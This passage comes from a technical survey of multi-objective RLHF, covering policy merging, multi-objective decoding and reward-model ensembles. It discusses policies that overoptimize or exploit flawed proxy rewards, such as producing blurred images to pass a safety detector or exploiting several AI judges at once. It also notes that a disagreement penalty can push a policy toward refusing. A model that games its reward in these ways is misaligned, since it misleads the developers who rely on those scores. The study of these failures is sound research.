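No merge of these two specialists can gain the other 0.26 points. The ideal coefficient is 0.5 for *x* and 0.8 for *y*, but a merge applies one coefficient to all parameters, and the best compromise is 5/7.

### How much a single coefficient can cost

Rame and colleagues bound this second loss in their Lemma 3. It covers two quadratic rewards, each of which may fall at a different rate in each direction:

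$$R_i(\theta)=R_i(\theta_i)-\sum_j \eta_i^j\,(\theta^j-\theta_i^j)^2$$

Let the user's reward be (1 − μ̂)*R*<sub>1</sub> + μ̂*R*<sub>2</sub>. Let *M* be the largest ratio, over all directions, between the rates at which the two rewards fall. Let Δ<sub>1</sub> be the amount of *R*<sub>1</sub> lost by going from the first specialist to the second, and Δ<sub>2</sub> the amount of *R*<sub>2</sub> lost by going the other way. Write *p* for μ̂(1 − μ̂), and Δ̄ for the weighted average (1 − μ̂)Δ<sub>1</sub> + μ̂Δ<sub>2</sub>. The gap between the best policy and the best merge is then at most

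$$\frac{p^2}{\bar\Delta}\cdot\frac{(M\Delta_1-\Delta_2)(M\Delta_2-\Delta_1)}{M+p\,(M-1)^2}$$

The proof starts by finding the ideal coefficient for each direction. A merge uses a single coefficient λ for all directions, and its loss in each one is proportional to the squared distance between λ and that direction's ideal. The best λ is therefore the weighted average of the ideals, and the remaining loss is a weighted variance of them. If the ideals lie between *a* and *b* and have weighted mean *m*, the Bhatia–Davis inequality limits this variance to at most (*b* − *m*)(*m* − *a*).

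In the example, *M* = 4, Δ<sub>1</sub> = 8 and Δ<sub>2</sub> = 20, so the bound is 0.62, while the actual gap is 0.26. The bound is loose because *M* is the same whichever reward falls faster. The bound therefore covers directions whose ideal coefficient is as low as 0.2, though the ideal coefficients in the example range only from 0.5 to 0.8. Using that range in the inequality gives exactly 0.26.

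If *M* = 1, the gap is zero and some merge is optimal. In the earlier case, where each specialist scores 1 on its own reward and 0 on the other, and the user weights the two rewards equally, the best merge scores 0.75 whatever *M* is. The best policy could score up to 0.78 if *M* = 2 and up to 0.92 if *M* = 10. With the same rates, doubling the distance between the specialists quadruples the loss.

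*M* would be hard to measure in a network with billions of parameters, and real rewards are only roughly quadratic. The lemma is therefore more useful for explaining when merging should go wrong than for predicting how much it will lose. Rame and colleagues suggest giving each parameter its own coefficient, based on how sharply the rewards respond to it. That would remove the loss in the quadratic model, but they point out that the sensitivities are hard to estimate at that scale.

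### Training on mixtures before merging

Bone Soup, the method of Xie and colleagues, keeps a single coefficient per policy but trains each policy on a mixture of all the rewards, with one reward dominant. In the example, one policy trains on 0.6*r*<sub>1</sub> + 0.4*r*<sub>2</sub> and ends at (1.8, −0.45), and the other trains on 0.4*r*<sub>1</sub> + 0.6*r*<sub>2</sub> and ends at (2.2, −0.71). Their average is (2, −0.58), which scores within 0.001 of the best possible. The two policies are closer together than the specialists and already lie near the curve of best trade-offs.

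That user wants a balance between the two training mixtures, which is the easiest case. The next table shows the same method's results for other users. Each entry is the loss compared with the best policy for that user.

| User's weight on *r*<sub>1</sub> | Specialists, coefficients equal to weights | Specialists, best coefficient | Bone Soup, mixtures of 0.6 / 0.4 | Bone Soup, mixtures of 0.8 / 0.2 |
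|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.001 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.12 |

Mixtures help users with moderate preferences but hurt those who care about only one reward. Milder mixing helps the first group slightly less and also does less harm to the second.

For *n* rewards, a matrix *B* describes the training mixtures, one per column. Each column has the value *b* for its dominant reward and *c* = (1 − *b*)/(*n* − 1) for each of the others:

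$$B=\begin{pmatrix} b & c & \cdots & c\\ c & b & \cdots & c\\ \vdots & & \ddots & \vdots\\ c & c & \cdots & b\end{pmatrix},\qquad \lambda=B^{-1}\hat\mu,\qquad \lambda_i=\frac{\hat\mu_i-c}{b-c}$$

The merging coefficients λ make the weighted average of the training mixtures equal the user's preference weights. With *b* = 0.8 and two rewards, a user who wants 0.9 and 0.1 gets coefficients of 1.17 and −0.17. The negative coefficient puts the merged policy beyond the first policy, on the side away from the second. A rewarded soup whose coefficients equal the preference weights is the special case *b* = 1. If *b* is too small, the policies are nearly identical, and users with strong preferences need large positive and negative coefficients.

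Xie and colleagues tested the method on question answering with T5-large, an older and smaller model, and on assistant and summarization tasks with Llama-2 7B. They compared it with rewarded soups, multi-objective decoding (MOD), and Rewards-in-Context (RiC). MOD combines the specialists' outputs instead of their parameters, and RiC puts the desired reward levels in the prompt. The table shows hypervolume, where higher is better.

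| Trade-off (Llama-2 7B) | Rewarded soup | MOD | RiC | Bone Soup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 1.06 | 1.08 | 0.45 | 1.24 |
| Helpfulness and humor | 1.12 | 1.09 | 0.66 | 1.24 |
| Faithfulness and preferred style of summary | 0.61 | 0.62 | 1.23 | 1.12 |

On question answering, Bone Soup had a larger hypervolume than rewarded soups, at 0.35 versus 0.28 for factuality and relevance, 0.86 versus 0.82 for completeness and relevance, and 0.20 versus 0.17 for factuality and completeness. It also beat rewarded soups in repeat runs with other random seeds. With all three rewards at once, policies trained on weighted sums beat the rewarded soup everywhere on the front, and Bone Soup beat those policies.

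Two further tests show that the gain depends more on the inverse matrix than on the exact mixtures. When Xie and colleagues merged the same policies without the inverse matrix, using the preference weights as coefficients, the result was worse than a rewarded soup on one trade-off and only slightly better on the other two. Eight matrices of randomly chosen mixtures all beat the rewarded soup, and the best of them ranked almost as well on average as the matrix the method selected.

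The geometry of the quadratic example is probably only part of the explanation. In that example, no policy can beat a specialist on the specialist's own reward, but in the experiments the merged policies sometimes did, even at the extremes. Xie and colleagues found that training on factuality alone quickly moved the policy away from its starting point and triggered an early stop, while training on a mixture of rewards was steadier and ended with higher factuality. They think each reward offsets errors in the others. Their method also moves each merged model further from the starting model, by a factor they tune on validation data. This step improved the front on its own and may account for some of the lead over rewarded soups.

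Bone Soup still needs only one full training run per reward. But to choose *b*, it trains every policy for 20% of the usual steps with each of three values, which adds about 60% more training steps, or 40% if the runs with the chosen value continue. Every run must also query all the reward models. Adding a reward later means retraining every policy, whereas a rewarded soup needs just one new specialist. Because each policy again trains on a weighted sum, an easy reward can dominate training, as one did in Li and colleagues' experiments even with a weight of 0.1. None of the evidence for Bone Soup includes human judgments, although GPT-4 also preferred its answers to the rewarded soup's on the one trade-off it judged.

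Rame and colleagues had already improved the front in captioning by adding a policy trained on the equal sum of BLEU1 and ROUGE to a soup of the two specialists. They took this as evidence that the two-specialist soup was not strictly Pareto optimal, and suggested that developers with enough compute for extra runs train a few policies on weighted sums and interpolate between them.

### Strongly opposed rewards

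The more two rewards conflict, the worse merging compares with training on their weighted sum. The captioning results of Rame and colleagues follow this pattern. Merging was clearly better on BLEU4 and ROUGE, the most similar pair of the three they tested. It tied on BLEU1 and ROUGE, and it was worse on BLEU1 and METEOR, where training a policy on METEOR lowers its scores on the other metrics.

Image generation gave the same result. The soup did well when the rewards were two models of visual appeal. Rame and colleagues then added a third reward, *nsfw*, which uses a detector to estimate how likely an image is to be safe. The detector flags poor-quality images less often, so this reward conflicts with visual appeal. With all three rewards, the policy trained on their sum scored higher than the soup.

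They offer two explanations. Specialists trained on opposed rewards probably move further apart, and linear mode connectivity can fail at that distance. The rewards may also respond to different parameters, which raises *M* and loosens the guarantee of Lemma 3. A handful of comparisons can't distinguish between these explanations. As a remedy, they propose training on the sum of the rewards first, then training the specialists from that better starting point, but they didn't test it.

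The *nsfw* reward is also misspecified. If a blurred picture passes as safe, a policy can score as safer by producing poor images. The weighted-sum policy may have handled the conflict better, but both methods optimized this flawed reward.

### Users whose preferences aren't a weighted sum

Lemma 1 guarantees an optimal merge only for users whose reward is a weighted sum of the proxies. Its proof also covers any user who is never worse off when an average score rises, because such a user also has a best policy on the Pareto front. Users who judge each answer as a whole are a harder case. Suppose two policies both average 5 out of 10 on helpfulness and on harmlessness. The first scores 5 on both in every answer, while the second alternates between answers that are very helpful but dangerous and answers that are safe but useless. Anyone who needs both qualities in the same answer will prefer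 the first policy, despite the identical averages.

Rame and colleagues concede that weighted sums can't express every human preference, but argue that interpolation still helps. They merged captioning specialists trained on BLEU1 and ROUGE, then scored the merges on metrics that neither specialist had trained on and that no weighted sum of the two can reproduce. As the coefficient moved from one specialist to the other, the merges scored above a straight line drawn between the two specialists' scores. The best coefficient depended on the metric, and for BLEU2, which is closely related to BLEU1, it was near the BLEU1 specialist.

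This is real evidence that a soup can partly serve preferences its developer didn't anticipate, but a curve that bulges upward doesn't show that any merge is close to the best policy for the new metric. To see why, add a third reward to the quadratic example:

$$r_3=-(x-3)^2-(y-1)^2$$

Both specialists score −4 on *r*<sub>3</sub>. Their midpoint, (2, 0), improves this to −2, while a policy trained on *r*<sub>3</sub> would score 0. Every merge of the two specialists lies on the line between them, but the best policy for *r*<sub>3</sub> does not, so using validation to choose a merge can yield nothing better than the midpoint.

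The captioning metrics are also related to one another, since they all compare a caption with the same human-written references. An objective that no reward measures may not be related to the others in this way. For instance, training for helpfulness and training for harmlessness could each reduce honesty, and then any average of the two specialists would be unlikely to restore it. Rame and colleagues recommend training on new and more varied rewards so that their mixtures cover more of what users want, but somebody has to notice the missing objective first.

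### Combining outputs instead of parameters

Shi and colleagues introduced multi-objective decoding in 2024. It uses the same specialists as a rewarded soup but keeps them separate. For each new token, every specialist assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and with the usual KL penalty the method combines them as

$$\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;\propto\;\prod_i \pi_i(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})^{\lambda_i}$$

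where *y*<sub>*t*</sub> is the next token and *y*<sub><*t*</sub> is the response so far. If one specialist gives two candidate tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives them 0.2 and 0.8, equal coefficients produce 0.6 and 0.4.

The formula comes from the fact that averaging the log-probabilities of fully trained specialists gives the optimal policy for the weighted sum of their rewards. This result is exact for whole responses but approximate when applied token by token, because rescaling the probabilities at each step ignores what is likely to follow each token. Merging adds a second approximation, that averaging parameters has the same effect as averaging outputs.

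A counterexample in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* shows that the second approximation can fail by itself. A model chooses among three responses, the reference policy gives each the same probability, and reward *i* is 1 for response *i* and 0 for the others. The network has two layers, and each specialist stores its preference in a different neuron, with a value of 1 in both layers. Merging multiplies that value by λ<sub>*i*</sub> in each layer, so the merged network gives response *i* a score of λ<sub>*i*</sub>² instead of λ<sub>*i*</sub>. A user with weights of 0, 1/3 and 2/3 needs scores that rise in steps of 1/3. Averaging the specialists' outputs with those weights produces such scores exactly, but no merge can, because the merging weights would have to be the square roots of the scores, which always add up to more than 1.

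The theorem proves only that a merge can miss the optimum, and in this case the shortfall is small. A merge with coefficients of about 0, 0.3 and 0.7 achieves around 88% of the possible improvement over the reference policy in the training objective.

MOD doesn't need linear mode connectivity, so it should have an advantage over merging when specialists have moved far apart, but it must run every specialist for each token. It shares the other limits of merging because it uses the same specialists. An error in one of their rewards, or an objective that all of them lack, affects both methods.

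### Conflicting measurements

The published comparisons don't settle whether merging or MOD gives better trade-offs, partly because each paper tests them as baselines for its own method. In Xie and colleagues' Llama-2 results, the two were nearly equal, and neither led on all three trade-offs. *Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result.

Swiss-Knife leaves the main model unchanged. A smaller model generates seven ways to continue the response, and three add-on modules score them for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The system puts the three sets of scores on a common scale, compares the candidates in pairs and picks one at random, with winners more likely to be chosen. Karmakar and colleagues tested seven settings of the preference weights, each on 120 prompts. An AI judge rated quality, safety and honesty, and the researchers combined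 the ratings into a harmonic mean, which is low if any one of the three is low. Swiss-Knife scored 0.797. The rewarded soup scored 0.708 and MOD 0.474, both below the 0.750 of the model they started from.

Three of the seven settings put all the weight on one objective, so the soup consisted of a single specialist and there was nothing to merge. Averaging those settings separately changes the picture:

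| Preference weights | Starting model | Rewarded soup | MOD | Swiss-Knife |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on one objective (three settings) | 0.751 | 0.650 | 0.475 | 0.788 |
| Spread over two or three (four settings) | 0.750 | 0.742 | 0.474 | 0.804 |

The actual merges were nearly as good as the starting model and much better than the specialists. Most of the soup's deficit comes from the specialists, above all the harmlessness specialist, which scored 0.998 for safety but only 0.408 for quality. A user who puts all the weight on harmlessness is asking for roughly that result, but its harmonic mean is low because the metric favors balanced scores regardless of the weights.

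This scoring favors Swiss-Knife, whose output barely changes with the weights. Its score varied by 0.028 across the settings, about as much as the score of the starting model, which does not use the weights. The correlation between an objective's weight and the result on that objective was 0.21 and not statistically significant. Karmakar and colleagues acknowledge that the weights change the output only slightly.

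The MOD result is harder to interpret. MOD scored low because it refused 66.6% of the prompts. But with all the weight on one objective, MOD and a soup should both behave exactly like that objective's specialist. If both methods used the same specialists, their scores in those settings should match, but they differ by 0.07 to 0.26. The experiment's implementation of MOD may be the cause. MOD produced 8.1 tokens per second, compared with 24.5 for the starting model and 2.1 for Swiss-Knife. MOD's slowdown is about threefold, as expected from running three specialists.

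Differences in scale can skew any method that combines scores during generation. Karmakar and colleagues found that the harmlessness module's scores varied about six times as much as the honesty module's, so equal weights without rescaling would have given honesty about 9% of the influence. When they removed the rescaling, the combined score fell from 0.741 to 0.524 on half the prompts.

The work on MOPO, a method that maximizes one objective while keeping the others above minimum levels, is more critical of merging but offers less direct evidence. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that rewarded soups and similar methods are fundamentally limited in what they can express and can't describe the whole front. The main experiments in the later dissertation version, *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, compare MOPO with RiC rather than with rewarded soups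 or MOD, on the grounds that RiC outperforms rewarded soups. With three objectives on a 7-billion-parameter assistant, MOPO scored 0.39 for helpfulness, 0.22 for humor and 0.17 for harmlessness, while RiC scored 0.25, 0.15 and 0.11.

A method that beats RiC doesn't necessarily beat a rewarded soup. In tests by Xie and colleagues, RiC had twice the soup's hypervolume on summaries but less than half on helpfulness and harmlessness. A more persuasive point in the dissertation, also made by Kim and colleagues, is that users may not be able to state meaningful preference weights. MOPO replaces the weights with minimum levels, which may be easier to explain, but it sets them automatically from the previous policy's results rather than from user input.

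## Averaging the scores of several reward models

An ensemble of reward models is meant to reduce the errors in each reward before any policy is trained, whereas merging policies leaves those errors unchanged. This works only if the models make different mistakes, so how the developer makes them differ matters a great deal.

### Building an ensemble

The simplest way to build an ensemble is to fine-tune one pre-trained model several times on the same comparisons, changing only the random seed. The seed sets the starting values of the new output layer and the order of the training examples. Coste, Anwar and colleagues built ensembles of five models this way in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2024). *RewardUQ* (2026) lists another option, which is to give each member its own random resample of the comparisons. Coste and colleagues gave every member all the data because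 models trained on less of it were less accurate.

For more variety, developers can pre-train several base models with different seeds or use models from different families, but both take more computation. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes two designs that take less. One puts several output layers on one shared network, and the other gives each member a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra parameters for a frozen network. The paper cites earlier work that found the adapters more effective against reward hacking. This is plausible, since members that differ only in their output layer all rely on the same features of a response.

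### Mean, minimum and variance penalty

Suppose *k* reward models give a response the scores *r*<sub>1</sub> to *r*<sub>k</sub>. Coste and colleagues compared three ways to combine them:

$$R_{\text{mean}}=\frac1k\sum_i r_i,\qquad R_{\min}=\min_i r_i,\qquad R_{\text{var}}=R_{\text{mean}}-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_i\big(r_i-R_{\text{mean}}\big)^2$$

They call the minimum worst-case optimization and the variance penalty uncertainty-weighted optimization. (Here λ is the strength of the penalty, not a merging coefficient.) The rules can disagree even about two responses and three models:

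| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Minimum | Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.600 | 0.10 | 0.537 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.550 | 0.50 | 0.549 |

The mean prefers A, while the other two rules prefer B. With the variance penalty, the preference changes when λ passes 0.4.

The better choice depends on why model 3 gives A a low score. If A is wrong but its confident tone raises its scores from the other two models, B is better. If A is a correct but unusual answer that model 3 can't score accurately, the cautious rules reject a good response. The minimum works as long as at least one member doesn't overestimate the response, but it also lets a single member that scores too low decide the result.

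Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula:

$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\Big(\frac1k\sum_i e^{-r_i/\beta}\Big)$$

The formula assumes an adversary who can put more weight on the lowest-scoring models but incurs a KL penalty, multiplied by β. A very large β gives the mean, and a β close to zero gives the minimum. In between, the formula is roughly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. For response A, the formula gives 0.533 at β = 1, close to the 0.537 in the table. At β = 0.1 it gives 0.21, but the variance approximation gives −0.03, which is lower than any model's score. Variance estimates from small ensembles are also poor, with a typical error of about 71% of the true value for five models.

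For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues set this β equal to the KL penalty used in training, so that λ = 1/(2β) needs no tuning. A KL penalty of 0.01 would give λ = 50, but Coste and colleagues used λ = 0.1 in a PPO experiment with that penalty. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a tuned λ may compensate for a variance that doesn't match the models' real errors. Their formula therefore seems more useful for understanding how the rules are related than for choosing λ.

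The cautious rules also require all the models to use the same zero point, which the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't set. Suppose model 3's scores for A and B were both 0.6 higher. A's mean would still be 0.05 higher than B's. But A's scores would be 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and B's would be 0.55, 0.6 and 1.1, so the minimum and the variance penalty would favour A instead of B. To prevent this, *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) adds a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) rescales each model's scores using held-out data, but cautions that one correction for all prompts can leave differences between models on particular prompts.

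### Tests against a gold reward model

Coste and colleagues used Gao and colleagues' design, in which a gold model stands in for human raters. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 1.4 billion, and the proxy reward models in the main tests had 44 million. The gold model labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In half of the experiments, the researchers then reversed 25% of the labels, because human raters often disagree on about that share of pairs.

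In best-of-*n* sampling with up to 12,500 candidates, all three rules ended with a gold score about 30% higher than the average single model's when the labels were clean and about 75% higher when they were noisy. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimization, but the mean did when the labels were noisy.

With PPO and no KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but didn't stop it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2 to stop it, which greatly reduced how much the policy could improve.

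The mean seems to have done worse because it let the policy move towards responses that some of the models overrated. With noisy labels, the variance among the five models during PPO grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their mean, but only about 20% when it trained with the variance penalty. Four models did about as well as five in most cases, and three did noticeably worse. Ensembling added to the gains from larger reward models or more data.

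The label noise in this experiment was easy to handle because labels reversed at random don't favour any type of response. Real raters may consistently prefer, say, longer answers, and every model in the ensemble would learn that preference.

### Why different pre-training helps more

Eisenstein and colleagues used real preference data and varied the random seed in both pre-training and fine-tuning. They pre-trained five T5 language models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters) and fine-tuned each one five times per task. This gave them 25 reward models for each task and size.

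On held-out comparisons, the 25 models were almost equally accurate, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points. They differed much more when choosing among new responses. Given 64 summaries of the same post, two of the largest models picked the same summary 43% of the time if they shared pre-training and 26% if they didn't.

The researchers then measured how much a reward model's scores overstate the quality of the summaries it selects. When one of the largest models was used to select the best of 64 summaries, its average score was 2.21 higher than for a single sample. The increase was 1.96 when measured with models that shared its pre-training, and 1.68 with models that had different pre-training. Scoring with models that shared its pre-training therefore revealed only about half as much overestimation as scoring with the others.

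Eisenstein and colleagues' explanation is that preference data doesn't fully determine a reward model. Several features of a text may explain the raters' choices equally well, and models that rely on different features will give similar scores to text that resembles the training data but different scores to text that doesn't. Pre-training strongly influences which features a model uses, and changing the fine-tuning seed has little effect on them.

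The next table compares ensembles of five of the largest reward models in best-of-*n* sampling. Each entry is the percentage of prompts for which a larger T5 reward model rated the selected response higher than one from the initial policy. A single reward model scored 85.3% on summaries and 77.9% on assistant replies.

| Rule | Summaries, fine-tuning seeds | Summaries, pre-training seeds | Assistant, fine-tuning seeds | Assistant, pre-training seeds |
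|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3 | 90.0 | 80.5 | 81.6 |
| Median | 86.7 | 88.9 | 79.0 | 79.8 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2 | 89.5 | 78.8 | 79.7 |
| Minimum | 86.8 | 88.3 | 78.8 | 79.2 |

Using reward models with different pre-training helped under every rule. The mean did best in every column. This differs from Coste and colleagues' tests, probably because optimization was much weaker here, with at most 64 candidates instead of 12,500. The cautious rules slightly outperformed the mean only for summaries scored by smaller models, whose errors vary more.

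The difference was larger in reinforcement learning. With the smallest reward models and a KL penalty of 0.025, the larger T5 model gave assistant policies an average score of −0.35 after training on a single reward model, 0.04 after training on the mean score of five models with different fine-tuning seeds, and 1.22 after training on the mean score of five with different pre-training seeds. But raising the penalty to 0.05 gave 1.75 with the same pre-training ensemble, so the policy had overoptimized even against that ensemble. A separate AI judge that had not trained on the preference data detected more reward hacking than the T5 model did. Some errors remained after averaging because all the ensemble members made them.

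### Later theory and measurements

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) proves that, as the number of reward models *n* grows, a policy optimized for their mean score approaches the true reward achieved by a policy optimized for the average model that their training process would produce. The proof assumes that the models come from independent runs of the same random training process and that all scores are bounded. The gap in true reward shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so halving it takes about four times as many models. The policy approaches the best possible one if the average model equals the true reward, and otherwise approaches one that is optimal for the wrong reward. The guarantee weakens as optimization gets stronger, because the constant in the bound can grow exponentially as the KL penalty falls.

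Using models from different families doesn't remove the problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) averaged the judgments of four language models, from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward was smoother than with a single evaluator, but the policy still found ways to exploit all four.

How well a variance penalty works also depends on how well disagreement predicts error. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) tested this on three preference datasets. Ensembles and other measures of uncertainty generally helped identify reliable scores, but the results varied between datasets. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) also discounts rewards on which annotators disagree, and reports up to 93.6% fewer hacking incidents. This is weaker evidence for language models because the tests used grid worlds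 and simulated robots with artificial annotators, and the ensemble consisted of networks that estimate future reward.

### The minimum within and across objectives

With several objectives, a developer could combine scores from models of the same objective, and could also combine scores across objectives. If five harmlessness models give different scores, at least some of them must be wrong, because they all estimate the same quantity. A helpfulness score and a harmlessness score may differ and both be right, since they measure different things. Taking the minimum within an objective guards against overestimating that score, while taking it across objectives helps prevent any one objective from being neglected.

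In this example each objective has three reward models, and all the scores use the same scale:

| Response | Helpfulness scores | Harmlessness scores | Minimum within each objective, then mean | Mean within each objective, then minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| D | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

C is certainly helpful but certainly not very safe. D is probably helpful and safe enough, but its safety is in doubt. Someone worried about faulty reward models would choose C, while someone worried about an unsafe assistant might choose D.

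The minimum score across objectives is also the lowest weighted sum that any preference weights can produce, since putting all the weight on the worst objective gives that score. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) uses this idea while a response is being generated, repeatedly shifting weight towards whichever objective is doing worst. Optimizing for the worst case disadvantages users with more common preferences, which *Which Preferences to Train On?* proves by comparing two policies. The first policy is better than the second by some amount for 90% of preference weights and worse by the same amount for the other 10%, which are also the weights it serves worst. A worst-case rule selects the second policy, even though the first is better on average.

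*RVPO* (Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra, 2026) applies a softened minimum across as many as 17 rewards, so that a high score for correctness can't hide a failure on safety or format. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, its 14-billion-parameter model scored 0.254, compared with 0.207 for GDPO. The softened minimum is approximately the mean minus a variance penalty, as in uncertainty-weighted optimization, but here the variance measures imbalance between objectives, not the accuracy of the scores.

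### How a penalty on disagreement moves the trade-off

A penalty within each objective can also change the balance between objectives. Suppose helpfulness and harmlessness have equal weight, and all the models give a draft response 0 on both. The policy can either add useful detail or make the instructions safer:

| Change | Scores on the improved objective | Mean | Variance | Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 |
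|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful detail | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.00 | 0.007 | 0.997 |
| Safer instructions | 0.3, 1.2, 2.1 | 1.20 | 0.540 | 0.930 |

The mean favours safer instructions, but the penalty shifts the score towards useful detail. Harmlessness keeps 78% of its improvement and helpfulness keeps nearly all of its own, so for this choice the equal weights act like weights of 0.56 on helpfulness and 0.44 on harmlessness, a trade-off the developer never chose.

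Disagreement has this effect only when it grows with the improvement. If the harmlessness models disagreed equally about every response, the penalty would lower all the scores by the same amount and have no effect on the policy. If they agreed about refusals but disagreed about borderline answers, the penalty would push the policy towards refusing. The penalty also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling the harmlessness scores doubles their mean but quadruples their variance, and the penalty would then leave only 55% of the harmlessness improvement. Subtracting the standard deviation instead of the variance avoids this scaling problem.

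Giving less influence to an unreliable reward can be sensible. The earlier example with normally distributed scores included a harmlessness model whose noise had a standard deviation of 3. The table adds two alternatives at the same KL divergence of 2:

| Harmlessness reward | Weights (helpfulness / harmlessness) | Helpfulness gain | Harmlessness gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.21 |
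| One model | 0.91 / 0.09 | 1.91 | 0.19 | 2.10 |
| Mean of five models | 0.50 / 0.50 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 2.05 |

Weights of 0.91 and 0.09 give the highest total with one harmlessness model, but they leave harmlessness with little influence. Averaging five models gives almost the same total and keeps the balance if their errors are independent. This is a good reason to try averaging before adding a penalty. If a penalty is still necessary, the developer should compare the trained policy's trade-off with the intended one. Raising the weight on harmlessness can restore the balance, but it also makes the policy optimize harder against the least reliable reward.

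Discounting uncertain scores has worked well with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that an AI judge checks one by one. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) found that every method that accounted for uncertainty about the criteria beat equal weighting. With the paper's own method, a 9-billion-parameter model reached 50.0% accuracy on difficult science questions, compared with 43.4% with the next best method. A rubric's criteria often contribute to the same overall judgment, so giving one of them less weight probably does less harm than giving less weight to a separate objective such as helpfulness or harmlessness.

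### Keeping a range of possible rewards

All of these rules reduce conflicting evidence to a single number. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, argue that an agent should sometimes stay uncertain instead. In one of their examples, Alice tells an assistant that she wants the shortest flight, but in the past she has usually bought the cheapest. The flights cost $1 for 9 hours, $2 for 5 hours, $6 for 2 hours and $9 for 1 hour. Her statement suggests that an hour matters nine times as much as a dollar, and her past choices suggest the reverse. Averaging the two rewards makes the assistant book the $2 flight, which is not the best choice under either reward. An assistant that considered all the intermediate trade-offs could ask her before booking.

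Multitask Inverse Reward Design starts from the behaviour that each reward produces. It picks a random proportion *b* and simulates a set of behaviours, with a fraction *b* from an agent following the first reward and the rest from an agent following the second. It then uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, to find a single reward that explains the whole set. Repeating this with other values of *b* gives a distribution over possible rewards.

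Under the method's model of slightly random behaviour, an agent that follows any reward in this distribution earns at least as much true reward as it would by following the worse of the two original rewards. Adding the rewards together does not guarantee this. The distribution also keeps whatever the two rewards agree on, which makes the agent more decisive but is a weakness if they share a mistake. A variant mixes individual parts of the two rewards, which makes the distribution more likely to include the true reward but leaves the agent less certain about what to do.

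The researchers tested both versions in a small simulated kitchen. When one reward favoured cake and the other toast, a sensible agent would make dough, which both need, and then stop until it learned more. Both versions balanced the two goals better than the alternatives did, although the agent sometimes did nothing. The method assumes that rewards are weighted sums of known features and that the agent can list every possible state. In a realistic setting, each sample from the distribution could require an expensive training run. For language models, the idea is most useful when the system can ask the user a question, because ordinary reinforcement learning still needs one number per response.

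### One reward model with two kinds of score

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, put two kinds of score into one model instead of training several models. A shared network turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers, *f*(*x*, *y*). One output layer, with parameters *u*, gives a single overall score and learns from ordinary comparisons. A second, with parameters *V*, predicts ratings *a* for attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. The training loss is

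$$-\log\sigma\big(u^\top f(x,y_w)-u^\top f(x,y_l)\big)+\big\|V^\top f(x',y')-a\big\|^2$$

averaged over each dataset, and the two datasets need not contain the same prompts or responses. The attribute ratings should make a shortcut harder to reward, because a poor response would have to look good in several ways. But good ratings are scarce, and a model trained only on them scores responses poorly. Learning from the much larger supply of comparisons is meant to make up for this.

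The main test was out of distribution: the prompts used to optimize the policy came from a different dataset than the reward model's training data. A 7-billion-parameter gold model scored the results. With a 2-billion-parameter reward model, two existing defences each failed in one setting. The gold score fell in best-of-*n* sampling with GRM, which also trains the reward model to generate text, and under PPO with ODIN, which scores quality and length separately. Averaging the outputs of a separate comparison model and attribute model gave steady gains under PPO, but did worse than the comparison model alone in best-of-*n* sampling. The joint model beat all of these methods in both settings.

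The joint model's overall score worked about as well alone as when averaged with the attribute ratings, so most of the benefit seems to come from the shared network. With 7-billion-parameter reward models, the ordinary model and GRM no longer showed clear hacking out of distribution, but the joint model still led to higher gold scores.

Zhang and colleagues didn't include an ensemble in the out-of-distribution test, but they compared one on RewardBench, a set of comparisons with known answers. The table shows average accuracy for 2-billion-parameter models:

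| Reward model | 400,000 comparisons | 40,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 68.2 | 64.2 |
| Ensemble of three | 71.0 | 65.2 |
| Joint model, overall score | 72.8 | 71.0 |

The joint model needs only one pass through the network for each response. It also had attribute ratings that the ensemble lacked, so the table doesn't show that joint training makes better use of the same data. The ensemble scored higher on reasoning in both cases, 67.6 against 62.7 in the smaller one.

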